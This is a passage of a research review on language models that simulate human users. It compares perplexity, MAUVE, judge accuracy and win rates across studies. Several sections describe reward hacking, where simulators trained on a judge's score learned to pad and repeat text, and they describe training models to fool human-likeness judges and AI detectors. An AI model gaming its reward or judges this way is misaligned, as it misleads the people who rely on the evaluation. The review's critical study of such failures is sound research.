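| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.9 → 32.2 | 0.967 → 0.773 | 3.80 → 5.86 | 0.969 → 0.501 |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.3 → 86.0 | 0.955 → 0.777 | 3.76 → 6.37 | 0.968 → 0.874 |

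Further training raised perplexity in all 30 combinations of model pair and corpus, and lowered MAUVE in 28. But which assistant is best depends on the measure. For playing a WildChat user, the best choice in this table is Mistral by perplexity and Qwen3 by MAUVE.

Qwen3 normally writes out its reasoning before it replies, which may explain some of its high perplexity. Kang and colleagues removed this reasoning from its replies, but human turns don't begin with reasoning either, so the model may have assigned a very low probability to their first tokens. This would matter most in short turns. Qwen3-14B's perplexity was 144 on the trip-planning conversations, where turns are short, and 6.4 on WildChat.

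The base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on MAUVE for Reddit, WildChat and LMSYS, except for Llama on the two chat collections. This is probably as high as any model could score. Kang and colleagues don't measure this ceiling by comparing human replies with other human replies, but it can be roughly calculated. If two sets of $n$ texts come from the same distribution and fall into $k$ clusters, chance alone makes their divergences from a mixture with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ about $\lambda^2 k/n$ and $(1-\lambda)^2 k/n$. The software's automatic setting makes about one cluster for every ten contexts, so $k/n$ is 0.1. With the usual scaling constant of 5, the area under the curve, which is the MAUVE score, is then about 0.97.

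On MultiWOZ and the trip-planning conversations, the base models scored only 0.46 to 0.71. These corpora are smaller, but the automatic setting would also make fewer clusters for them, so sample size doesn't explain the drop. In both corpora the user has a list of goals, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that base models can lose track of what the user wants.

The near parity between a model's perplexity on human text and on its own samples also depends on the corpus. On WildChat, the base models had perplexities of 3.6 to 4.3 on human messages and 5.4 to 9.8 on their own. The instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral also had higher perplexities on their own messages than on human ones, so not every assistant writes in a narrow style that it can easily predict.

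Kang and colleagues measured variety by comparing each model's eight replies to the same context. The Vendi score converts the similarities between replies into an effective number of different replies, from 1 if they all mean the same to 8 if they are unrelated. On Reddit, base models scored 6.2 to 6.5 and further-trained models 3.3 to 5.1. The real difference may be larger, because they removed exact duplicates before computing the score. They had only one human reply per context, so the human score is unknown, and a model could be more varied than people are.

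### Where the assistant comes out closer

For MultiWOZ, Kang and colleagues also had a classifier label what each generated turn does, such as informing or requesting. They compared the frequencies of these dialogue acts with those of the human turns. Their measure is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q),$$

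which is zero when the two distributions are identical. In the three-act sequences, only the act under test comes from the model, and the surrounding acts are human.

| Model | Single acts, base → further trained | Three-act sequences, base → further trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.198 → 0.265 | 0.346 → 0.407 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.181 → 0.195 | 0.330 → 0.346 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.168 → 0.107 | 0.325 → 0.310 |
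| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.175 → 0.119 | 0.325 → 0.321 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.190 → 0.138 | 0.338 → 0.343 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.180 → 0.184 | 0.331 → 0.389 |

In three of the six pairs, the further-trained model's mix of single dialogue acts is closer to the human mix. Kang and colleagues mention Qwen2.5 as an exception, but still conclude that perplexity, MAUVE, dialogue acts and diversity all point in the same direction. For Qwen2.5-14B on MultiWOZ, the measures diverge widely. Instruction tuning quadrupled its perplexity on human turns, from 5.1 to 20.1, and nearly halved its Vendi score, from 4.9 to 2.6. Yet its MAUVE rose from 0.713 to 0.750, and its mix of single acts moved closer to the human one. In three-act sequences, the tuned model's advantage over the base model nearly disappears, so it seems to use each act about as often as people do without ordering the acts much better than the base model does.

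None of these measures isolates how many wishes a user expresses per turn. In the trip-planning conversations, a language model marked where a turn expressed a wish from the user's private list. Human turns contained 0.9 wishes on average, base models' turns 0.9 to 1.2, and instruction-tuned models' turns 2.8 to 6.6. In one conversation, the partner opened by asking how the user was. The person and the base model said they were fine, while the instruction-tuned model went straight to asking for places with outdoor seating that were careful about COVID. Kang and colleagues caution that the instruction-tuned models tended to copy the list's wording, which made their wishes easier to detect and inflated the count.

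### A base model writes and an assistant chooses

Base models occasionally write a turn that doesn't belong in the conversation. To catch such turns, Kang and colleagues propose a *tandem* of two models. The base model draws $N$ candidate replies, and an instruction-tuned or reasoning model reads the conversation, picks a candidate and copies it word for word. In one version, the second model first writes a plan of what the user believes, wants and intends. In another, it takes the first candidate that passes every item on a checklist.

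The selector cannot rewrite anything, so its own style stays out of the reply. This also limits what it can add. A reply has to be among the candidates before the selector can choose it, so

$$p_{\text{tandem}}(u \mid c) \le N\,p_{\text{base}}(u \mid c).$$

The selector can eliminate bad replies but can't supply good ones that the base model hardly ever writes.

The tandem of Mistral-24B-Base, which generated replies, and Qwen3-14B, which chose among them, had the most human-like dialogue acts, scoring 0.088 for single acts and 0.280 for three-act sequences. Its MAUVE on WildChat was 0.967, practically the same as the base model's. It scored lower than the base model on Reddit (0.934 versus 0.966) and higher on MultiWOZ (0.866 versus 0.674). But when Qwen3-14B chose among replies from Qwen3-14B-Base, MAUVE on MultiWOZ fell from 0.712 to 0.403, so the benefit depends heavily on the pairing.

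According to the paper's abstract, tandem models have the best overall accuracy and diversity. But the Mistral tandem's replies were less varied than the base model's on all five corpora. On Reddit, for example, the tandem's Vendi score was 5.4, compared with 6.2 for the base model. The tables don't include perplexity for tandems. Computing it would require the probability that the selector picks the human reply, which neither model provides directly.

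### Training a model to write the user's turns

Naous and colleagues used fine-tuning instead of selection. They trained two Llama base models on the user's side of 343,951 WildChat conversations, producing UserLM-1b and UserLM-8b. GPT-4o summarised what the user wanted in each conversation, leaving out the details. The models learned to write each user turn from this summary and the conversation so far, and to produce a special token when the user stopped writing. No user appears in both the training and the test data.

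The table gives perplexity on human messages, without and with the stated goal.

| Model | WildChat, no goal | PRISM, no goal | WildChat, with goal | PRISM, with goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserLM-8b | 5.60 | 14.92 | 4.33 | 7.42 |
| UserLM-1b | 8.30 | 18.58 | 7.78 | 10.33 |
| Llama3-8b-Instruct | 26.19 | 40.25 | 21.40 | 36.29 |
| Llama3.2-1b-Instruct | 26.08 | 35.02 | 16.08 | 20.80 |
| Llama3-8b-Base | 98.29 | 89.98 | 48.13 | 40.86 |
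| Llama3.2-1b-Base | 37.68 | 84.00 | 29.09 | 53.54 |

UserLM-8b predicts users' messages far better than the other models here, including on PRISM, which it wasn't trained on. Every model predicts better when given the user's goal. Some of that improvement may be unrealistic, because GPT-4o wrote the goal from the whole conversation, including the messages to be predicted.

### Why the two studies rank base models and assistants differently

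When no goal is stated, the 8-billion-parameter base model in this table does much worse on WildChat than its instruction-tuned version, at 98.29 compared with 26.19. Kang and colleagues found the opposite for the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, with 4.33 for the base model and 5.30 for the instruction-tuned one. Their base model, which wasn't trained as a user simulator, even scored lower than UserLM-8b, at 5.60. The two generations of Llama use the same tokenizer, so tokenization doesn't explain the conflicting results.

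Some differences between the studies would raise or lower every model's perplexity. Naous and colleagues scored opening messages, which have no earlier turns to help with prediction, while Kang and colleagues left them out. Naous and colleagues also removed near-duplicates from WildChat, including one prompt template that accounted for 81,196 conversations. Kang and colleagues removed duplicates, but some near-copies may have remained, and a message that follows the same template as the previous one is easy to predict. These differences help explain why Naous and colleagues reported much higher perplexities, but not why the two studies ranked the base model and the assistant in opposite order.

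The prompts could have changed how the models ranked. Naous and colleagues tried several prompts for the assistants and kept the one that gave the lowest perplexity on WildChat validation data. It described users as making typos and avoiding typing more than they have to. Naous and colleagues don't report what text the base models received. Kang and colleagues gave their base models a plain transcript with the labels "User" and "Assistant", a format common on the web. If Naous and colleagues instead used the special markers that chat software puts around each turn, their base models would have had little or no training on those markers.

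Two details in the table suggest that something disrupted the base models' predictions. Without a goal, the larger base model did far worse on WildChat than the smaller one, though larger models normally predict text better. Perplexity also differs greatly between the studies, at 98.29 in one and 4.33 in the other. That is a difference of 3.1 nats per token, in a collection where user messages average about 300 tokens. Missing context should raise the loss most in the first few tokens, because the message itself soon shows what kind of text it is.

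Base models also lost their disadvantage once both kinds of model had learned the format. When Naous and colleagues trained user models on the same data, those that started from base models had lower perplexity on PRISM than those that started from instruction-tuned models, at both sizes. Kang and colleagues' result is therefore probably the better guide to which kind of model predicts users better during a conversation. Their study doesn't settle the question for opening messages, where an instruction to write like a chatbot user may help a good deal. A direct test would score the same turns in both formats and report the opening messages separately.

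### What UserLM writes

Naous and colleagues also had the models write user turns for PRISM conversations.

| Measure | Llama3-8b-Instruct | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in vocabulary between first messages | 81.3% | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Overlap with the words of the stated goal | 24.0% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| F1 for ending where the user did | 3.5 | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
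| Detector's confidence that a person wrote the text | 0.2% | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |

UserLM-8b is the closest to people on every measure that has a human figure for comparison. The assistants' low F1 scores for ending conversations partly reflect how rarely they stop, since F1 drops sharply when a model misses most endings. GPT-4o-mini's endings usually coincided with real ones, but it ended so few conversations that its F1 was only 15.3. The detector, a commercial program called Pangram, was given only first messages of 50 to 200 tokens, so its result doesn't cover the shorter messages that people often send.

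The choice of starting model also affected these results. A version of UserLM-8b trained from the instruction-tuned Llama scored 56.5% with the detector, compared with 80.2% for UserLM-8b itself, and its F1 for endings was 57.0, compared with 63.5.

Naous and colleagues then had UserLM-8b talk to GPT-4o about programming tasks and mathematical word problems. Although the model had low perplexity, its unfiltered replies weren't good enough for this. The researchers stopped it from starting a message with "I", "You" or "Here", and from ending the conversation. They also discarded exact repetitions and messages of more than 25 words or fewer than three. The faults these filters removed would hardly affect perplexity.

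GPT-4o solved 57.4% of the tasks when UserLM-8b played the user and 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o did. Naous and colleagues take the lower figure as the more realistic one. But most of the drop comes from mathematics, where success fell from 85% to 46%, compared with 70% to 63% in programming. Every piece of information in the mathematical problems was necessary, and UserLM-8b revealed only 76.5% of it on average, compared with 97.1% for GPT-4o, so some problems must have been unsolvable as stated. Real users also leave things out, but none did these tasks, so it isn't clear which simulator came closer to how they behave.

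### UserLM as an airline or shop customer

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. They used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent serves airline and shop customers and a language model normally plays the customer. The people played the customer in the same 165 tasks with the same agent, with three conversations per task.

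UserLM-8b averaged 4.8 identifiers per turn, such as order numbers and email addresses, compared with 2.6 for people. It used words of certainty in 10.6% of turns, compared with 1.0% for people, and words of uncertainty in 3.0%, compared with 7.3% for people. It also sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

This is nearly the reverse of its behaviour on PRISM, where it used few words from the stated goal. τ-bench's detailed instructions may explain the change, because they resemble the kind of goal that Naous and colleagues avoided in training. Their early experiments showed that a simulator given a fully detailed goal just repeats it, so they trained the model on general goals.

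For each measured behaviour, with a model average of $m$ and a human average of $h$, Zhou and colleagues calculate

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(m,h)}{m+h}.$$

UserLM-8b's identifiers score 70 on this scale. Scores like this one are combined into four behaviour scores. The overall score averages those four with two others: how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matches its success rate with people, and how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. Groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7 overall. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. UserLM-8b scored 62.0, lower than Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model of similar size, which scored 69.5.

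The formula lowers the score more for a given gap when the behaviour is rare. UserLM-8b expressed certainty more often than people did, by 9.6 percentage points, and scores only 17 for it. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of turns and people in 15.3%, a gap of 33.7 points, yet it scores 48. The overall ranking therefore depends partly on which rare behaviours the researchers chose to count. On one of the four parts, which covers frustration, accusations and changes of plan, UserLM-8b scored 80.0, the third highest of the 31.

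Prompting could also improve some measures while worsening others. On 50 of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, and express uncertainty and frustration. Polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But uncertain turns rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Comparing behaviour over whole conversations

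*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with WildChat users, using 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. Each simulator received a real user's goal and held a new conversation with an assistant. A language model then described how the user behaved, including what they asked for, how they reacted and how they expressed themselves, without naming the topic. The researchers embedded these descriptions and sorted them into 500 clusters, as MAUVE does with texts. They calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the histograms for real and simulated users. They did not take the square root, so two sets with no clusters in common would score 0.69.

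To check the clusters, 15 people looked at sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another, and tried to pick the odd one out. They succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

| Users compared with real ones | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
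| HumanLM-opinion | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.423 | 0.608 |

Even the best simulators resemble real users far less than other real users do. On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced too many thanks and friendly greetings and too few terse commands. Some of the gap may come from the setup, because the WildChat users were talking to ChatGPT while the simulators talked to Qwen3.5-122B. People might also have behaved differently with Qwen, and the comparison between real users doesn't include this change of assistant.

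UserLM-8b had the smallest gap on writing, though Mehri and colleagues warn that its training data overlap with the test conversations. Its ranking also depends on what the researchers embed. When they embedded the user's messages from the coding conversations instead of the descriptions, UserLM-8b had the lowest MAUVE of all 24 simulators, 0.438, compared with 0.713 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With the descriptions, UserLM-8b scored higher than Llama, 0.093 to 0.049. Mehri and colleagues argue that the descriptions are the better basis because messages look alike mainly when they share topics and vocabulary. But the result for the messages still matters to someone who needs a simulator to word its requests as users do.

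They also compared Qwen3.5-4B-Base with its further-trained version. On writing, the base model had a gap of 0.557 and the further-trained model 0.609. The base model was closer to the human level, as in the results from Kang and colleagues, but still far from it. The two studies don't conflict, because this model is small and the measure is different. Still, a near-perfect MAUVE score on single turns doesn't guarantee that a base model will behave like a person through a whole conversation.

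### Whether low perplexity carries over to another task

UserLM-8b's advantage in prediction carried over from WildChat to PRISM. With no stated goal, its perplexity rose from 5.60 on WildChat to 14.92 on PRISM, but every other model's perplexity on PRISM was higher. In both collections, people write to a chatbot as themselves. The customer service tasks instead give the user a role, a set of facts and a problem to resolve. On these tasks, UserLM-8b was less human-like overall than many models not trained to play the user.

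The performance of other specialised simulators depends just as much on the task. HumanLM-opinion, a version of the simulator trained by Wu and colleagues, nearly tied for the smallest gap on coding in the study by Mehri and colleagues. In the customer service study it scored 46.9, the lowest of all 31 simulators. The two studies also measure different things, so the change of task may not fully explain the difference.

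Zhou and colleagues attribute the weak results of specialised models partly to their limited ability to follow complex role-playing instructions. They report no perplexities, so we can't tell whether UserLM-8b predicts real customers badly, or predicts them well and still writes poor turns. Comparing its perplexity on the turns the 451 people wrote with that of other open models would help to show which. If it predicts those turns well, choosing among several candidate replies might be enough to fix its output; otherwise, it probably needs training on conversations with customers.

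## Human judges, classifiers and training towards a single score

Another way to measure resemblance is to have a judge guess whether a person or a model wrote a text. Alan Turing proposed such a test in 1950, in which a human judge questions a person and a machine in writing. In newer versions, the judge may see only one reply, and may be a language model or a *classifier*, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort texts. The judge can use any difference, so researchers don't have to decide in advance whether length, wording or repetition matters.

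### What a judge's accuracy can show

Suppose a judge sees one reply at a time, and half the replies come from people and half from a model. With $p^*$ for the human distribution and $p$ for the model's, the best accuracy any judge could reach in context $c$ is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\sum_u \left|\,p^*(u \mid c) - p(u \mid c)\,\right|.$$

The best possible judge would tell human replies from model replies with 50% accuracy if the two distributions were identical, and 100% if they had no replies in common. Real judges usually do worse. An accuracy of 80% on enough replies therefore shows that the distributions differ, but 50% may only mean that the judge is poor.

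Small tests also leave judges' accuracy uncertain. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), Finnish judges played 36 games against a language model and a person, and the researchers had expected them to beat chance. The final verdict was right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. That is close to guessing, but with only 33 decided games, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 69%.

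Judges also sometimes mistake real people for machines. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) argues from this that the test measures how normal somebody seems rather than whether they are human. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test with spoken dialogues, people correctly classified only 70% of the conversations between two humans. We should therefore expect judges to label a perfect simulator a machine about as often as they do a real person.

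### Differences that human judges miss

Judges can fail to tell two sets of texts apart because the texts overlap or because the judges miss real differences. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, separated these possibilities by measuring the texts as well as the judges. People and two GPT models answered questions about short stories in which, for example, a character lies or misunderstands something. The researchers kept only correct answers, then showed each of 3,824 people one story with one human answer and one AI answer, and asked either which answer was human or which was AI.

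A simple classifier using 12 features, including length, typos and punctuation, identified the source of 98.3% of the pairs with GPT-4 and 92.5% of those with GPT-5. GPT-5's answers were therefore closer to human ones, but still easy to tell apart from them. The table shows how well people and the models themselves did as judges. A score of zero means guessing, and a negative score means the judges were systematically wrong. Because each pair received so few judgments, the researchers' small-sample correction limits the score to about 2.6.

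| AI answers by | Judges | "Which is AI?" | "Which is human?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | People | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| GPT-5 | People | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

People became worse at the task as the model became better at it. GPT-4's answers had been longer than people's. GPT-5's were not much longer, but many judges still treated length as a clue. Most people made little use of the remaining clues, which were GPT-5's denser punctuation and lack of typos. People who often used chatbots did better when asked which answer was AI.

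The comparison favours the classifier, which learned from labelled pairs while each person made a single judgment. The texts were also answers to comprehension questions, and the models had not been instructed to sound human. The study shows that people can miss differences a classifier finds, but its percentages don't apply to conversation.

*HAL* (Hasan, Zhao and Hoque, 2026) reanalysed 557 games from an earlier Turing test. The original players identified the human 54.6% of the time, while GPT-5 did so 64.8% of the time from the transcripts. Accuracy rose to 77.5% when GPT-5 instead rated each conversation on 32 traits and a classifier learned how to weight the ratings. The transcripts therefore contained a lot of information that the players hadn't used.

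However, language models aren't always the better judges. Two open models were right about 40% of the time on the same transcripts, which is worse than guessing. On the spoken dialogues in *Human or Machine?*, nine models averaged 45% accuracy and the best reached 63%, compared with 73% for people. Several of the models classified most dialogues as human, so their low accuracy is weak evidence of how human the machine speech was.

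### A classifier for social media replies

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on replies from X, Bluesky and Reddit. Eight had between 4 and 8 billion parameters and one had 70 billion. Each model received a message and a description of a real user, and wrote a one-sentence reply as that user. The researchers then trained a classifier based on BERT, an older language model, on equal numbers of human and generated replies, and tested it on replies it hadn't seen.

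The classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. Base models were the hardest to detect, and the 70-billion-parameter model was no harder to detect than the small ones. Some of this accuracy may come from the setup, because the models had to write one sentence and the people didn't, and word count was among the most useful features on Bluesky and Reddit. The human replies in the classifier's data answered different messages from the ones the models answered, so the test, like MAUVE on replies alone, doesn't measure whether a reply fits its context.

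Pagan and colleagues then tried to make the replies harder to detect. Adding ten of the user's earlier replies to the prompt lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Describing the user's personality made almost no difference. Fine-tuning helped some instruction-tuned models but made several base models easier to detect. Finally, they had each model write 20 replies and used a second classifier to pick the most human-looking one. After these changes, the BERT classifier was still right 70–80% of the time.

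The check is good because the researchers used one classifier to pick the replies and a different one to test them. If they had reported the first classifier's accuracy instead, the replies would have looked more human than they were.

Pagan and colleagues also used the cosine similarity of embeddings to measure how close each reply was in meaning to the real one. The table gives the median similarity for the original setup and for two ways of choosing among the 20 replies.

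| Reply | Bluesky | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Closest to the real reply | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Hardest to detect | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The results give only weak support to the paper's conclusion that sounding human and matching the real reply's meaning are competing goals. The two methods chose the same reply in 5–10% of cases, and picking at random would give 5%. If the goals conflicted, the overlap should be below 5%. Choosing the reply that was hardest to detect also left similarity about the same as with no selection. Within a set of 20 replies, the two qualities therefore look nearly unrelated.

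Similarity fell slightly when the researchers improved the prompts. This could be because the models became less predictable, since varied replies score lower on average than typical ones, as they do with BLEU. Whatever the cause, a simulator chosen by one measure will probably not be the best by the other. The similarity method also can't be used in a real simulation, because it requires the reply that the person actually gave.

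### Winning too often

In many tests, the judge sees a human reply and a model's reply side by side and guesses which is the human's. Researchers often report how frequently judges choose the model's reply, and they treat a higher rate as better. Hasan and colleagues, for example, cite a test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of comparisons.

Kang and colleagues dispute this reading because a judge who picks the model as the human 70% of the time can evidently tell the two apart but is applying the wrong label. Reversing every answer would make the judge right 70% of the time. GPT-4 made this mistake when it had to pick the human answer in the study by Zhao and colleagues. It used length, the most informative clue, but assumed that longer answers were human.

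A model can also win by lacking variety. Suppose again that 60% of people accept an invitation and 40% decline, and that accepting strikes judges as slightly more human. A model that always accepts wins all of the 40% of comparisons in which the person declined and half of the 60% in which both accept, for a total of 70%. A model that declined as often as people do would win only 50%.

Judges who see one pair at a time can't notice the missing refusals, but the absence would be obvious in a larger sample. If ten different people received such invitations, there would be only a 0.6% chance that all ten accepted. A judge who saw ten replies from one source could therefore identify the model almost every time.

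Kang and colleagues propose training a classifier on many replies from both people and the simulator, and retraining it whenever the simulator changes. In the example, the classifier would learn that only people refuse. They recommend giving it a language model's full internal state instead of an embedding designed to capture meaning, because much of what distinguishes people is how they say something.

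They also argue that differences no human judge would see can matter in practice. A chatbot trained on simulated users may come to represent them differently from real users, and could then improve its behaviour only towards the simulated ones.

A model can have a win rate of 50% without matching human conversation perfectly. If it always won in half the contexts and always lost in the others, it would average 50%, but a judge who knew the pattern would never be wrong. Researchers can check for this by collecting several judgments per context and reporting how much the win rate varies between contexts.

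### Training on similarity to the real reply

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) tested how training a model to score higher on one measure affects its scores on others. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters, to write the next turn in dialogues from DailyDialog, the corpus of invented practice conversations.

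One version was trained with ordinary fine-tuning on the real replies. Two others were trained with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model writes several replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A language-model judge set the score, or reward, by rating how similar each reply was to the real one and how much of the real reply's information it contained. One of these two versions wrote out its reasoning before replying. The last version also reasoned first, but it was trained to raise the log-probability of the real reply.

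| Training | Mean log-probability of real replies | Wins against the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Fine-tuning | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Judge's reward | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's reward, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Log-probability, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

If these log-probabilities are averages per token, as they appear to be, perplexity fell from 35 to 5.6 with fine-tuning and to 3.5 with the last method, but rose to 81 and about 27,000 with the two judge-based methods. The judge's score rose to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it, so the model with the highest perplexity would have looked best on that score alone.

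Some of the drop to −10.2 may come from how the calculation handles reasoning. Suppose a model's reasoning leads it to accept an invitation half the time and decline it half the time, and the model then gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.99. Its overall probability of accepting is one half, a log-probability of −0.69, but averaging the log-probability of accepting over the two kinds of reasoning gives −2.3. Training on log-probability therefore discourages a model from settling on an answer while it reasons, while training on the judge's score doesn't.

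Two annotators produced the win rates by comparing 100 replies from each model with the real ones, and ties seem to have counted as half a win. The difference between 47.25% and 49.75% is then five judgments out of 200, too few to show that reasoning helped. It is much clearer that the judge-trained models failed completely. But the annotators picked the more natural and appropriate reply, which isn't quite the same as picking the one a person wrote.

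### Why a score loses its value as a target

Before training, the judge's score was reasonable evidence. Gandhi and colleagues considered four qualities for it to rate but dropped style and intention, on which even Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, agreed poorly with people. For the two they kept, the correlation was above 0.5 both between Claude's ratings and people's and between the small judge's ratings and Claude's.

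Those correlations came from ordinary replies, where a reply that covers more of the real one's content usually does resemble it more. Training then rewarded whatever the judge scored highly, including replies unlike any in the original check. The models learned to write at great length, confirm details nobody had questioned, repeat recent turns word for word, and put several alternative replies in brackets. When the researchers added a reward based on length, the models learned other ways to raise their scores. This is an example of what economists call Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target.

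Even a judge without such weaknesses would distort the model. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting distribution $p_0$, with a strength $\beta$. For a reward $r(u,c)$, the ideal result of training is

$$p(u \mid c) \propto p_0(u \mid c)\, e^{\,r(u,c)/\beta}.$$

Gandhi and colleagues give $\beta$ as 0.001 in one place and 0.01 in another. Even at 0.01, if one reply scores 0.1 higher than another, full training would multiply its probability relative to the other reply by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The model would give the highest-scoring reply nearly every time, however many other replies people give.

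Training on log-probability, by contrast, doesn't reward a loss of variety, because log-probability is highest on average when the model's distribution matches people's. But a model can predict well and still write badly, so the human win rate, which none of the methods optimized, is better evidence for training on log-probability. UserLM's high marks from a commercial AI detector are also somewhat informative, since its developers hadn't trained it to fool that detector.

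Hasan and colleagues give an example of a milder loss of variety. They combined the 16 most informative traits from the Turing-test transcripts into one score and trained models to raise it. Oddly, the score adds points for typos and brief replies but deducts them for natural, idiomatic phrasing and playful humour, perhaps because the AI players in those games had overdone both.

People who chatted with simulated patients rated the trained Qwen2.5-14B as more human in 61.8% of its comparisons, against 53.6% for the original model. Each comparison was between two models, with no real person included, and with only about 200 comparisons per model, the eight-point gap could be due to chance. The trained model's conversations also became more alike in several ways, including how brief they were and how they asked follow-up questions. Win rates don't measure this loss of variety, which might even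 raise them.

Designers can block a trick once they know about it. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) rewards a simulator for mentioning every part of its goal, which it could do by reciting its instructions. The simulator is therefore given only a vague version of the goal, while the judge scores it against the detailed one. It also earns a reward for fooling a classifier, but this reward is the same for any score above 0.5, so the simulator gains nothing by looking more human than that.

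### Training to fool a judge

*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* uses the judge's guess itself as the reward. A large language model reads a user's earlier messages, then the real reply and the simulated one in random order. It gives a rating $s$ from 1, if it is sure that the real reply is the human one, to 7, if it is sure that the simulated one is. The reward is

$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}.$$

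In one example from the training data, a user asked a chatbot where rain comes from. The user's real next message was "is it safe to drink the rain". The model wrote "What is the water cycle?", which followed more naturally from the chatbot's answer. The judge preferred the real message, mostly because it lacked a capital letter and a question mark, although four of the user's seven earlier messages had both.

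The cap at 5 exists because early versions learned to write replies that the judge rated more human than the real ones. But a rating of 4 means the judge can't tell the two apart, so the reward still favours replies rated slightly above 4.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on real replies, then trained it further with different rewards. They used Reddit threads and PRISM, a dataset in which people write to chatbots. For three of the resulting models, 360 people tried to pick the real user's reply, which gave 600 judgments per model on each dataset.

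| Training | Wins on chat | Wins on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49% ± 6 | 41% ± 5 |
| Then similarity to the real reply | 50% ± 6 | 52% ± 5 |
| Then fooling the judge | 57% ± 5 | 50% ± 5 |

The paper concludes that training to fool a judge works better than training for similarity. On chat it did produce more wins, but by Kang and colleagues' argument its 57% is an overshoot, since a perfect copy would win 50% of the time. People's accuracy against this model was 43%, so the paper ranks it as the hardest to distinguish. The language-model judge used for evaluation also rated its chat replies at about 4.3 on average, above the midpoint. The fine-tuned model's 49% is closer to a perfect copy's score, though an average can't show whether the model is one.

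On Reddit, both kinds of further training raised the win rate from 41% to about 50%, and the difference between them could easily be chance. This result doesn't support a sharp separation between matching content and seeming human, which the paper describes as separate qualities. People found the Reddit task harder and took longer over it, so the researchers treat these results as a rough check.

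GPT-5, which had no extra training, provides clearer evidence that the two qualities can differ, because its long Reddit replies scored high on similarity but low on human-likeness. In one thread, a White House adviser had lost access to top-secret intelligence and said he wouldn't ask the president for special permission. The real user joked in one line that the adviser would get his wife to ask, while GPT-5 wrote a polished commentary about spin and consequences.

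Training for similarity ended very differently in the Turing-reward study than it did for Gandhi and colleagues, whose judge-trained models never won. Several differences in method could explain this. The Turing-reward study started from a fine-tuned model and used a judge with 397 billion parameters instead of 3 billion. Its similarity score was also lower for replies with irrelevant additions and zero for replies that copied the context or sounded like an assistant. Training on a judge's score therefore doesn't always ruin a model, and a stronger judge with a stricter rubric probably takes longer to exploit.

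### A disagreement about log-probability

The two papers also disagree about training on log-probability with reasoning. Gandhi and colleagues found it the best of their methods, while in the Turing-reward study it did worse than both of the other rewards. But the second study didn't run the same method. For a context $x$, reasoning $z$ and real reply $y$, the original training step follows

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\nabla \ln p(y \mid x, z)\big] + \mathbb{E}_z\big[(\ln p(y \mid x, z) - b)\,\nabla \ln p(z \mid x)\big],$$

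where $\nabla$ is the direction in which to adjust the model and $b$ is the average reward for the context. The left-hand term teaches the model to give the real reply a higher probability after its reasoning. The other term makes helpful reasoning more common. The Turing-reward study dropped the left-hand term because training was more stable without it. Its model had already learned from real replies during fine-tuning, but the further training rewarded only the reasoning and no longer taught it directly how to reply.

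The studies also differed in their evaluation and data. The second study scored this version only with a language-model judge, and left it out of the human test because its scores were low. That judge was a different model from the one used in training, but it followed much the same criteria, which gives the model trained on them an advantage. Gandhi and colleagues relied on log-probability and two annotators. One study used invented dialogues, while the other used messages from known users.

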